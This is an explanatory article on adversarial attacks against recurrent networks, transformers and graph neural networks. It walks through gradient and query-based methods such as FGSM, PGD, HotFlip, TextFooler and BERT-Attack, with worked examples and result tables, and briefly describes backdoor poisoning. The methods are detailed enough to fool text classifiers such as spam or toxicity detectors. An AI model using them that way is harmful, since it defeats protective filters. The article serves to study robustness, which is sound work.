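# Adversarial attacks on transformers, recurrent networks and graph neural networks

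## What the three kinds of network compute and what counts as an attack

An adversarial attack is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) changed each pixel in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon, although the two versions look the same to a person.

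In *Trustworthy AI*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) survey successful attacks on many models other than image classifiers, including recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sentences, and graph neural networks, which process nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, are also vulnerable. In all three families, the damage depends on how a change to the input travels through the network to the output, and this path differs between families.

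### What each network computes

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time. Each item, say a word, first becomes a list of numbers called an embedding. The network keeps a running summary of the sequence, the hidden state h, and updates it at every step t:

h_t = tanh(w h_(t−1) + u x_t + b)

Here x_t is the new item, h_(t−1) is the old state, and w, u and b are weights learned in training. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) starts from this update. A last layer turns the state into an output. Some classifiers use only the final state, while the film-review classifier that Papernot and colleagues attacked averages over all steps. Every item so far can influence the state, but the state has a fixed size and can hold only a summary of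 them. The first word of a 70-word review goes through 69 further updates before it reaches the final state. The popular LSTM (long short-term memory) variant adds gates that control how much of the old content survives, but information still passes through every update.

Transformers drop the running summary. In the design of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, each token (a word or piece of a word) produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. One attention head combines them as

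Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. For a single token the calculation runs as follows. The head multiplies the token's query with every key, which gives one score per token, and divides the scores by √d to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, the attention weights. The head's output for that token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

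Since the weights add up to 1, raising one token's weight lowers the total weight of the others. For example, two tokens with scores 2 and 0 have weights 0.88 and 0.12. If an attacker edits the second token so that its score rises to 3, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73, and the first token loses most of its contribution even though the attacker did not change it.

In an encoder, a transformer that processes a whole text at once, every token can receive information from every other token in a single layer. In a decoder, which generates text, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, because the network sets the attention scores for later tokens to minus infinity. Vaswani and colleagues note that the longest path between two positions stays constant for attention but grows in proportion to sequence length for recurrence. They also add a positional encoding, numbers that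 mark the token's position, to each embedding because the weighted sum alone ignores word order.

Graph neural networks work by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme of two equations. For a node v with neighbours N(v), one layer computes

m_v = Σ M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), summed over all w in N(v)

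new h_v = U(h_v, m_v)

The learned function M makes a message from the two nodes' current vectors and the features e_vw of the edge between them, and U combines the summed messages with the node's current vector to produce its new one. The graph convolutional network, a standard target in the attack literature, is a simple case. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, count each node as its own neighbour and divide every neighbour's vector by the square root of the product of the two nodes' numbers of connections. They then sum the results, multiply by a weight matrix and set negative entries to zero. After k such layers, a node's output can depend on the features of only those nodes within k steps of it.

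The edges in a graph convolution determine how much each neighbour contributes, as attention weights do for tokens in a transformer. An attacker who adds an edge to a node introduces a new message and shrinks the messages the node already receives, because it now has more connections.

### An attack as a search for the highest loss

Training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the model's output for input x is far from the right answer y. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as

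maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ in S

The set S contains the changes the attacker may make, and the limit on these changes is called the budget. For images, the budget is usually the maximum amount ε by which each pixel value may change. For text, it may be the maximum number of words replaced, and for graphs, the maximum number of edges added or deleted.

Papernot and colleagues reverse the problem and look for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. Work in the first form tends to report robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly at a stated budget. Work in the second form usually reports an average size of change, which can't be compared directly with robust accuracy. A third measure, the attack success rate, is the share of inputs the model first got right on which the attack succeeds. Mądry and colleagues trained a small network to 99.2% accuracy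 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A simple attack with ε = 0.3 reduced this to a robust accuracy of 6.4%, so the success rate was about 94%.

An attack budget makes sense only if the changes it allows leave the correct answer the same. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn all the images into the same grey square, and no classifier can then tell them apart. The reported 70% therefore reflects a weak attack.

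A threat model specifies what the attacker can change, what they know and what they want. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, separates evasion from poisoning. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the data used to train it. Liu and colleagues describe a form of poisoning called a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants a trigger in training examples that carry a wrong label, and the trained model then gives that label to inputs containing the trigger. The distinction between evasion and poisoning is less sharp on graphs. Kipf and Welling's network trains on the same graph whose unlabelled nodes it later classifies, so altering an edge is poisoning if done before training and evasion if done afterwards.

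A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, but can estimate the gradient numerically from many such queries. Liu and colleagues consider the black-box case more realistic. White-box tests still matter because they come closer to the worst case.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong output. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that this distinction disappears when there are only two classes. Graph researchers also use "targeted" for an attack on chosen nodes, whatever wrong label those nodes receive, which causes some confusion between the two literatures.

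### Following the gradient

How does an attacker find a good δ without trying everything? Backpropagation, the routine that computes how the loss changes with each weight, can equally compute how it changes with each input number. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. If the loss were a straight-line function of the input, the best change under a per-pixel limit would be easy to read off: move every number by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

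x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For example, suppose a classifier with two features computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "positive" whenever the score is above zero. The input (0.6, 0.9) has a score of 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 and is correctly classified as positive. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), the loss is 0.55 and its gradient is (−0.85, 0.43). FGSM moves each feature by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, so with ε = 0.15 it lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which gives (0.45, 1.05). The score falls to 0.9 − 1.05 = −0.15, the loss rises to 0.77, and the classifier no longer answers "positive". Moving both features by 0.15 in any other combination of directions would leave the answer positive.

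The score fell by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, and that sum grows with the number of features. With a thousand features and weights of average size 0.1, a change of only 0.01 per feature shifts the score by 1. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the strongest possible attack for a given ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell threes from sevens, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

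They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because these networks, too, behave largely linearly. That explanation has not held up as well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests it directly and finds more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM can work either way, since it needs only a gradient whose signs give a direction that increases the loss, but a curved loss is a good reason not to rely on a single large step.

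Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)))

The number α is the step size. The projection Π moves any point that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed point, which for a per-pixel limit means clipping each number. In the two-feature example, steps of 0.05 lead from (0.6, 0.9) through (0.55, 0.95) and (0.5, 1.0) to (0.45, 1.05). A fourth step would overshoot to (0.4, 1.1), and the projection brings it back. PGD gains nothing there because the gradient's signs never change. In a deep network they do change, and the extra steps pay off. Mądry and colleagues tested a network hardened against attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a budget of 8 on the 255-step pixel scale:

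| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Every row tests the same network, so using FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by ten points. To see whether a longer search would find much worse inputs, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses. They conjecture from this that no other method relying on gradients alone will do much better, though isolated points with higher loss may exist.

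Adversarial training uses the same search as a defence. At each training step, an attack changes the inputs to raise the loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those changed inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and cut its error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that training on FGSM examples gives no resistance to PGD at large budgets, and trained against PGD instead.

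A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another, which works because different models often make the same mistakes. It is usually weaker than a direct attack. The hardened CIFAR-10 network, for example, kept 64.2% accuracy against seven-step PGD examples from an independently trained copy, compared with 50.0% when the attacker used the network's own gradients.

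An adaptive attack is designed for the specific model or defence under test. Liu and colleagues report that several detectors, built to distinguish adversarial inputs from natural ones, failed once researchers deliberately tried to evade them.

### Why words and edges are harder than pixels

All of this assumes an input that can change by small amounts. Pixel values are discrete, but a single step is invisible, so rounding barely weakens the attack. Changing one word to another is never that small a step. The film-review classifier of Papernot and colleagues represents each of 10,000 dictionary words by 128 numbers, and a gradient step on those numbers nearly always ends at a point that matches no word. They therefore choose a real word that lies roughly in the direction of the gradient. Changing about 9 words per review, in reviews averaging 71 words, made the classifier wrong on all 2,000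 reviews. However, the classifier had been trained on these reviews, and the substitution rule doesn't check that the new text still means the same.

The second difficulty is that a small edit can change what a sentence means. Zhang and colleagues give the example of deleting a negation, which reverses the sentence's sentiment, so a classifier that then changes its answer has made no mistake. Readers and spell-checkers also detect altered words, whereas people don't notice altered pixels. A limit on the number of replaced words is therefore a poor constraint unless it is combined with some test of meaning and grammar.

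An edge is also either present or absent. Kipf and Welling store their citation networks as tables of zeros and ones. The gradient with respect to an entry estimates the effect of a small change in that entry, but an attacker has to add a whole edge or none. There are too many combinations of edges to try them all. Cora, one of those networks, has 2,708 papers and so about 3.7 million possible links, and there are more than 10³⁰ ways to pick just five of them. Attackers on graphs often use a continuous relaxation, in which an edge may temporarily take any value between 0 and 1, while attackers on text mostly search word by word.

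## How attacks search for damaging changes to text

An attacker cannot try every combination of word substitutions, even for a short text. With 50 candidate replacements for each of 20 words, a sentence has about 10³⁴ possible versions. The attacker therefore needs an efficient way to find the few damaging changes, using the gradient in a white-box attack or repeated queries in a black-box one. Both approaches work on recurrent networks and transformers.

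### Scoring swaps with a gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use a single gradient computation to score every possible swap of one token for another. Replacing token a with token b moves the input from embedding e_a to embedding e_b. If the loss L were a straight-line function between those two points, it would rise by

estimated rise = (e_b − e_a) · ∇ₑL

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. (The original formula uses one-hot inputs, which represent a token as a single 1 in a long row of zeros. The chain rule turns it into this form.)

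For example, take the earlier two-feature classifier, which answers "positive" when the score 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero, and suppose that x₁ and x₂ are now the embedding of one word in a positive review. The word is "good", at (0.6, 0.9), where the gradient is again (−0.85, 0.43). Changing "good" to "decent", at (0.4, 1.0), moves the embedding by (−0.2, 0.1). The estimated rise in loss is (−0.2)(−0.85) + (0.1)(0.43) = 0.21. The same sum for three candidates gives:

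| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| decent | (0.4, 1.0) | +0.21 | +0.24 |
| fine | (0.5, 0.8) | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| great | (0.9, 0.7) | −0.34 | −0.27 |

The attacker picks "decent", which lowers the score to 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the classifier outputs "negative". The estimates rank the three words correctly, but the estimate for "great", the word farthest from the original, is off by 0.07 because the loss is nonlinear.

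One backward pass yields the gradient at every position, so HotFlip can rank all swaps without running the model on any of them. Each swap makes the gradient out of date, so the attack recomputes it. To find swaps that work well together, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the b most promising partly changed texts at each step and extends each of them. A search for r swaps takes about b × r forward and backward passes. Measuring the exact loss of every swap instead would multiply the number of passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet, which is a factor of 14,000 for 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

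Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that builds each word's embedding from its characters and passes the embeddings to a two-layer LSTM. They trained it on AG's News, a set of short news items on four topics, and allowed the attack to change up to 10% of the characters. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of the items even when they counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. At a confidence threshold of 50%, it changed 4.2% of the characters on average. In one story about the centenary of Soweto, replacing "mood" with "mooP" was enough to change the answer from World to Science/Technology.

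Small misspellings can fool a classifier because the misspelt word can be far from the original in embedding space. The classifier's nearest neighbours for "loral", a misspelling of "local", include "moral" and "coral". People can usually still read the word, and human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

Fooling a network by swapping whole words proved much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that classifies film reviews word by word. They required the old and new words to share a part of speech and their vectors to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). They also excluded function words such as "the". Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled the network on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

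### Ranking words by querying the model

Later word-level attacks had far higher reported success rates and did not use gradients. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which needs only the model's confidence in each label. The attack first deletes each word in turn and measures how far confidence in the correct label drops. It then works through the words from the largest drop to the smallest, skipping function words.

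For each word, TextFooler collects up to 50 close neighbours from word embeddings built to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It discards those with a different part of speech and tries each of the others in the text. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the text before and after the swap into vectors, and TextFooler rejects the swap if their cosine similarity is too low. If any remaining candidates change the model's answer, the attack chooses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

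Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, a transformer encoder pre-trained on a large collection of text to fill in missing words. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the attack, with the percentage of words changed in brackets.

| Dataset | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 78.0 → 2.8 (14.3) | 80.7 → 3.1 (14.9) | 86.0 → 11.5 (16.7) |
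| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 89.2 → 0.0 (3.5) | 89.8 → 0.3 (5.1) | 90.9 → 13.6 (6.1) |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.8 → 1.1 (8.3) | 96.0 → 2.1 (10.6) | 97.0 → 6.6 (13.9) |
| AG's News | 91.5 → 1.5 (15.2) | 91.3 → 3.8 (18.6) | 94.2 → 12.5 (22.0) |
| Fake news articles | 96.7 → 15.9 (11.0) | 94.0 → 16.4 (10.1) | 97.8 → 19.3 (11.7) |

BERT kept somewhat more accuracy than the other two on every dataset, and attacking it took more queries (1,134 per IMDB review, compared with 666 for the LSTM). Either BERT's pre-training or its architecture could explain this. The advantage disappears on SNLI, a textual entailment dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0%, and cut the accuracy of ESIM, a model built on LSTMs, from 86.5% to 5.1%.

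The ranking step matters a great deal. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy was still 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG's News.

TextFooler's list of synonyms for a word is the same in every sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the context. It also ranks the words first, by replacing each with a mask symbol and measuring how far the correct label's score falls. It then runs BERT once on the whole unmasked sentence and takes the most probable tokens at each position as candidates. If it masked "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. For sentiment tasks, the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT doesn't distinguish them from synonyms.

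On Yelp, BERT-Attack reduced a fine-tuned BERT to 5.1% accuracy by changing 4.1% of the words, less than a third of the share TextFooler changed. It reduced accuracy to 11.4% on IMDB by changing 4.4% of the words, and to 10.6% on AG's News by changing 15.4%. It also reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 96.0% to 1.1% on Yelp and from 89.8% to 10.2% on IMDB. In one film review, changing "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend" was enough for the attack to succeed.

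The training data partly explains such errors. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, counted how often the removed words and their replacements occurred there. On AG's News, the median word that TextFooler removed had occurred 736 times, and the median replacement 18 times. BERT-Attack's replacements were much more common, with a median of 344. However, for both attacks, about two thirds of the removed words had their highest relative frequency in the correct class, compared with about a quarter of the replacements, so even a classifier that just counted words would make mistakes on such texts.

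If unfamiliar words cause many of the errors, training on them should help. Hauser and colleagues added texts with randomly chosen near-synonyms to BERT's training data, which lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. The rate fell below 5% on both datasets when they also made eight randomly altered copies of each attacked text and added up the model's scores for them. However, TextFooler had prepared the attacked texts against the model without this last step, and an adaptive attack that queries the complete system might do better.

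### Optimising a distribution over tokens

TextFooler and BERT-Attack choose a replacement for one word before moving to the next. The attack in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses gradients to adjust all positions together. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it keeps an n × V table of numbers, Θ. Applying softmax to row i gives the probability of each token at position i. Each row starts with 12 or 15 in the original token's entry and zero in the others. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives the original token a starting probability of 84% or 99%.

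Picking a definite token at each position would block the gradient, because a tiny change in Θ usually leaves the pick unchanged. The attack therefore uses a continuous relaxation called Gumbel-softmax, which gives token j at position i the share

exp((Θ_ij + g_ij) / T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv) / T)

Here each g is a fresh random number from the Gumbel distribution, and a lower temperature T brings the shares closer to a single choice. For two tokens whose scores with noise are 2 and 1, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1, but 0.99 and 0.01 at T = 0.2. The target model receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by these shares. Because every step is smooth, backpropagation can compute how the loss changes with each entry of Θ.

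The attack lowers the average of this sum over random draws:

margin loss + λ_lm × fluency penalty + λ_sim × similarity penalty

The margin loss reaches zero when a wrong label outscores the correct one by a chosen margin. The fluency penalty is the negative log-probability that a separate language model assigns to the text. For the similarity penalty, Guo and colleagues use BERTScore, which uses context-dependent vectors to compare each original token with its closest match in the new text. The two weights λ set how much each penalty counts. A TextFooler threshold rules out any swap that fails it, whereas a penalty only adds to the loss, so a damaging swap can still go through.

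After 100 gradient steps, the attack forms a text by sampling real tokens from the final probabilities. It repeats this up to 100 times, stopping when the target model misclassifies a text. Guo and colleagues tested the attack on the transformers BERT, GPT-2 (a text generator) and XLM (a cross-lingual model).

| Dataset | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 94.8 → 6.6 | 94.4 → 5.4 | 95.1 → 2.5 |
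| Yelp | 97.8 → 2.9 | 96.3 → 3.4 | 97.3 → 4.7 |
| IMDB | 93.8 → 7.6 | 87.6 → 0.1 | 93.0 → 3.0 |

Sentence similarity ranged from 0.82 to 0.98 in these nine tests, but the share of words changed was not reported. The attack can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them.

Because the result is a distribution, an attacker can keep drawing new texts from it and try them on another model. Guo and colleagues optimised Θ on GPT-2 and tested up to 1,000 draws per input on BERT, using only BERT's predicted label. BERT's accuracy fell to 8.8% on AG's News after an average of 107 queries, and to 2.6% on Yelp after an average of 43. A single adversarial text is much less likely to fool another model. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT the IMDB reviews that had fooled their LSTM, it classified 87.9% of them correctly.

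All these success rates are for models from 2017 to 2021. Researchers still run the older attacks, often on models of similar size. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies TextFooler and BERT-Attack to models with 110 to 250 million parameters, and *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) includes S4, a state-space model, among its targets. Work on larger models has moved towards other methods. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to generate adversarial text against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which are prompted to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. *LBA* (2026) addresses attackers who see only a model's predicted labels and can make only a few queries. The percentages for BERT and GPT-2 are therefore a poor guide to how often the same searches would succeed on a current large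 model.

### Whether the changed text still means the same

Like deleting a negation, substituting a word can change the correct answer as well as the model's. TextFooler changed one film review from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's answer switched from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the altered review.

Jin and colleagues had two human judges per task check their examples. The judges' labels for the original and altered texts matched for 92% of the MR sentences and 85% of the SNLI pairs. The judges also rated the similarity in meaning at 0.91 and 0.86, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. But people may call two texts similar because most of the words are the same. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, therefore asked judges directly whether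 the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, closer to "not sure" than to "agree". For half of the examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original.

Morris and colleagues then looked for limits that people would accept. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the original and changed texts, and rejected swaps that added grammatical errors. Judges now agreed on average that the meaning was the same, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, the rate on IMDB went back up to 87.1%. Some attacks still worked under the strict limits,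 such as changing "skip the film" to "skip the films", which switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

These limits also affect comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines a set of altered texts, but the difference came from TextFooler's looser limits. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often on MR (95.0% against 91.1%), although it needed about 40 times as many queries.

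Hauser and colleagues found a further weakness in TextFooler's similarity check. It compares each new text with the previous version and not with the original, so a series of small changes can drift a long way. Correcting this alone removed much of the attack's success against BERT:

| Limits on TextFooler | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| As implemented | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Same thresholds, compared with the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |
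| Word similarity 0.7, text similarity 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Word similarity 0.8, text similarity 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Hauser and colleagues consider the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 too strict, because these also exclude many swaps that people accept. Even so, they estimate that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks, and less than 2% of BERT-Attack's, preserve meaning. Crowd workers rated individual swaps in context, and only 24% of TextFooler's scored better than "somewhat agree" for preserving meaning. An attack usually needs several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every one passes. With three swaps, the chance is 0.24³, or about 1.4%. They average this chance over the actual numbers of swaps to get their estimates. The calculation treats swaps as independent, which they admit is untrue, but they expect this to make the estimates too high.

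That standard is stricter than a classifier needs, because a review can lose some of its meaning and still be plainly positive. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative, including altered reviews that had already fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. People labelled 88.8% of unaltered reviews correctly and 85.9% of TextFooler's, which was not a statistically significant difference. They labelled 71.1% correctly for BERT-Attack and 55.4% for two other attacks that take their candidates from a language model, which is little better than guessing. So most of TextFooler's successes on reviews are real errors by the model, even if few of them preserve the exact meaning. Many would still look odd to a reader, as participants recognised 60.3% of the altered texts across all nine attacks in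 the study as computer-altered.

Entailment leaves much less room for a change in meaning. Jin and colleagues point out that if the first sentence says a kid is running, changing "kid" to "girl" in the second turns entailment into neutral. The penalties in the distributional attack don't prevent such changes either. In one of Guo and colleagues' successful examples, the attack changes "there is no assigned value" to "there is varying assigned value", and the target's answer switches from contradiction to entailment. The second sentence no longer makes the claim that produced the contradiction, so the old label can't show that the new answer is wrong.

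## How errors travel through the hidden state of recurrent networks

TextFooler attacks an LSTM and BERT in the same way, but the effect of a changed word spreads differently through each network. In a recurrent network such as an LSTM, the changed word can affect later steps only through the hidden state, and each of those steps shrinks or enlarges the effect. An attacker with access to the weights can calculate how much the effect shrinks or grows.

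### Unfolding the network in time

Recurrence at first looked like an obstacle to gradient attacks. The chain rule finds a gradient by working backwards from the output to the input, but a recurrent network contains a loop, because its hidden state feeds back into itself. Papernot and colleagues note that the loop rules out a direct use of the chain rule and that earlier work on attacks had left the problem open. They solved it with unfolding, a technique from the 1980s that engineers already used to train such networks. Unfolding writes out a separate copy of the update for every step. For three steps this gives

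h_3 = tanh(w tanh(w tanh(w h_0 + u x_1 + b) + u x_2 + b) + u x_3 + b)

which contains no loop. For a 71-word review, the result is an ordinary network with 71 layers that share the same weights, and each layer takes in one new word. Backpropagation then gives a gradient for every word.

The same formula shows how much an early input matters to a late state. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², so a small change in one state changes the next by the factor

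∂h_t / ∂h_(t−1) = w (1 − h_t²)

The input x_k enters at step k with the factor u (1 − h_k²). The chain rule then multiplies this by one further factor for each later step:

∂h_T / ∂x_k = u (1 − h_k²) × Π w (1 − h_t²), with the product over t = k+1, …, T

If the states stay near zero, each term 1 − h_t² is close to 1, and ten steps multiply a perturbation by about w¹⁰.

| Recurrent weight w | States near | Factor per step | Share left after 10 steps |
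|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.00000002 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

In the third row, tanh is saturated, or nearly flat, so almost none of the perturbation gets through. In the last row the perturbation grows, but not for long, because the state has to stay between −1 and 1. With w = 1.1 and no input or bias, the state drifts away from zero and settles near +0.50 or −0.50, where the factor is only 0.82. A tiny change made while the state is near zero can still have a lasting effect by determining which of the two values the state settles at.

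In a real network the state is a vector and each factor is a matrix, so a perturbation can shrink in one direction and grow in another. The attacker can look for a direction in which it grows.

The best words to attack also depend on how the network uses its states. Take a 71-word review, with w = 0.9, u = 1 and states near zero. If the classifier uses only the final state, the best place to attack is the end of the review, since the last word has a sensitivity of 1 and the first word 0.9⁷⁰, or about 0.0006. If it averages all 71 states, the best place is the beginning, since the first word contributes to every state and has a sensitivity of about 0.14, compared with 0.014 for the last.

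### What the gates of an LSTM change

An LSTM keeps a second vector, the cell state C, and updates it by

C_t = f_t C_(t−1) + i_t C̃_t

h_t = o_t tanh(C_t)

Here C̃_t is the new content, and the forget gate f_t, the input gate i_t and the output gate o_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state. With the gates held fixed, a change in the old cell state changes the new one by the factor f_t, so the product of sensitivities along this path is a product of forget gates. A forget gate of 0.99 leaves 90% of a perturbation after ten steps and 49% after 70, while a gate of 0.5 leaves 0.1% after ten. The path from one cell state to the next has no tanh, so saturation doesn't block the perturbation. This design is meant to keep gradients from vanishing in training, but it also lets the effect of changing an early word reach the end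 of the text.

The gates actually change with the input, which gives the attacker more options. A word that pushes the forget gate towards zero erases what the cell stored from earlier words, and a word that pushes the input gate towards zero adds nothing to the cell. Each change also alters h_t, which helps set the gates at the next step. In selective state-space models, a more recent family, the input also controls how much of the old state is kept.

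### Choosing words by the signs of the Jacobian

Papernot and colleagues used unfolding to compute the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. On their film-review classifier, which averages the outputs of an LSTM over all the words, the attack works as follows:

1. For each word, compute how the score of the current class changes with each of the word's 128 embedding numbers, and keep only the signs.
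2. Pick a word. Subtract each dictionary word's embedding from the embedding of the picked word, and find the dictionary word for which the signs of the difference best match the signs from step 1.
3. Swap the two words. If the classifier's answer hasn't changed, go back to step 2 with another word.

A close match in step 2 means that the swap moves most of the embedding numbers in the direction that lowers the current class's score. The rule uses only signs, so the distance between the old word and the new one doesn't affect the match. In the earlier two-feature example, with the score 2x₁ − x₂ and the word "good" at (0.6, 0.9), the signs to match are (+, −). Subtracting "decent" at (0.4, 1.0) from "good" gives (0.2, −0.1), which matches fully. Subtracting "dreadful" at (−2, 3) from "good" gives (2.6, −2.1), which matches equally well, although this swap reverses the meaning.

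The attack misled the classifier on all 2,000 training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06 per review. In one negative review, replacing "I" with "Excellent" in "I wouldn't rent this one" was enough to mislead it.

The network had largely memorised these reviews. It classified 100% of them correctly before the attack, compared with 78.21% of about 500 test reviews, so the experiment doesn't show how many changes an unseen review would need. Papernot and colleagues leave the grammar and meaning of the altered text to future work. The search was also not very efficient. TextFooler later defeated an LSTM on nearly all IMDB reviews by changing 5.1% of the words, compared with 12.9% in this attack, even though it had to use near-synonyms. The models and reviews differed, so the comparison is rough.

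A second experiment attacked a network that outputs a sequence. There is no wrong class to aim for in this case, so the attacker chooses a target sequence y* and looks for the smallest change δ that satisfies

‖f(x + δ) − y*‖ < Δ

where Δ is the error the attacker is willing to accept. Papernot and colleagues trained a small network without gates on 100 artificial pairs of sequences, each ten steps long, with five input values and three output values per step. They built the data so that outputs depended strongly on inputs one or two steps earlier. To change a particular output step, the attack selects input values with a large derivative for that step and small derivatives for the others. In the example they show, it altered one output value at step 5 and another at step 8 by making large changes only to one input value at step 4 and one at step 6. The gaps of one and two steps match the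 delays built into the data. They give no success rate for this experiment.

### Computing each perturbation as the input arrives

Unfolding requires the whole sequence, so an attacker can't use it on a signal that is still coming in. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed this requirement by treating the network as a control system, with the hidden state as the system's state and the perturbation as the control input.

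The attacker chooses a function V(h) that falls towards zero as the hidden state moves into the region for the correct class. At every step, the attack adds

d = α sign(slope of V with respect to the state × slope of the state update with respect to the input)

which pushes V upwards by as much as a change of size α allows, to a first approximation. The calculation needs the weights, the current state and the current input, but no future inputs. The current state already contains the effect of all earlier perturbations, so the attack adjusts to its own progress.

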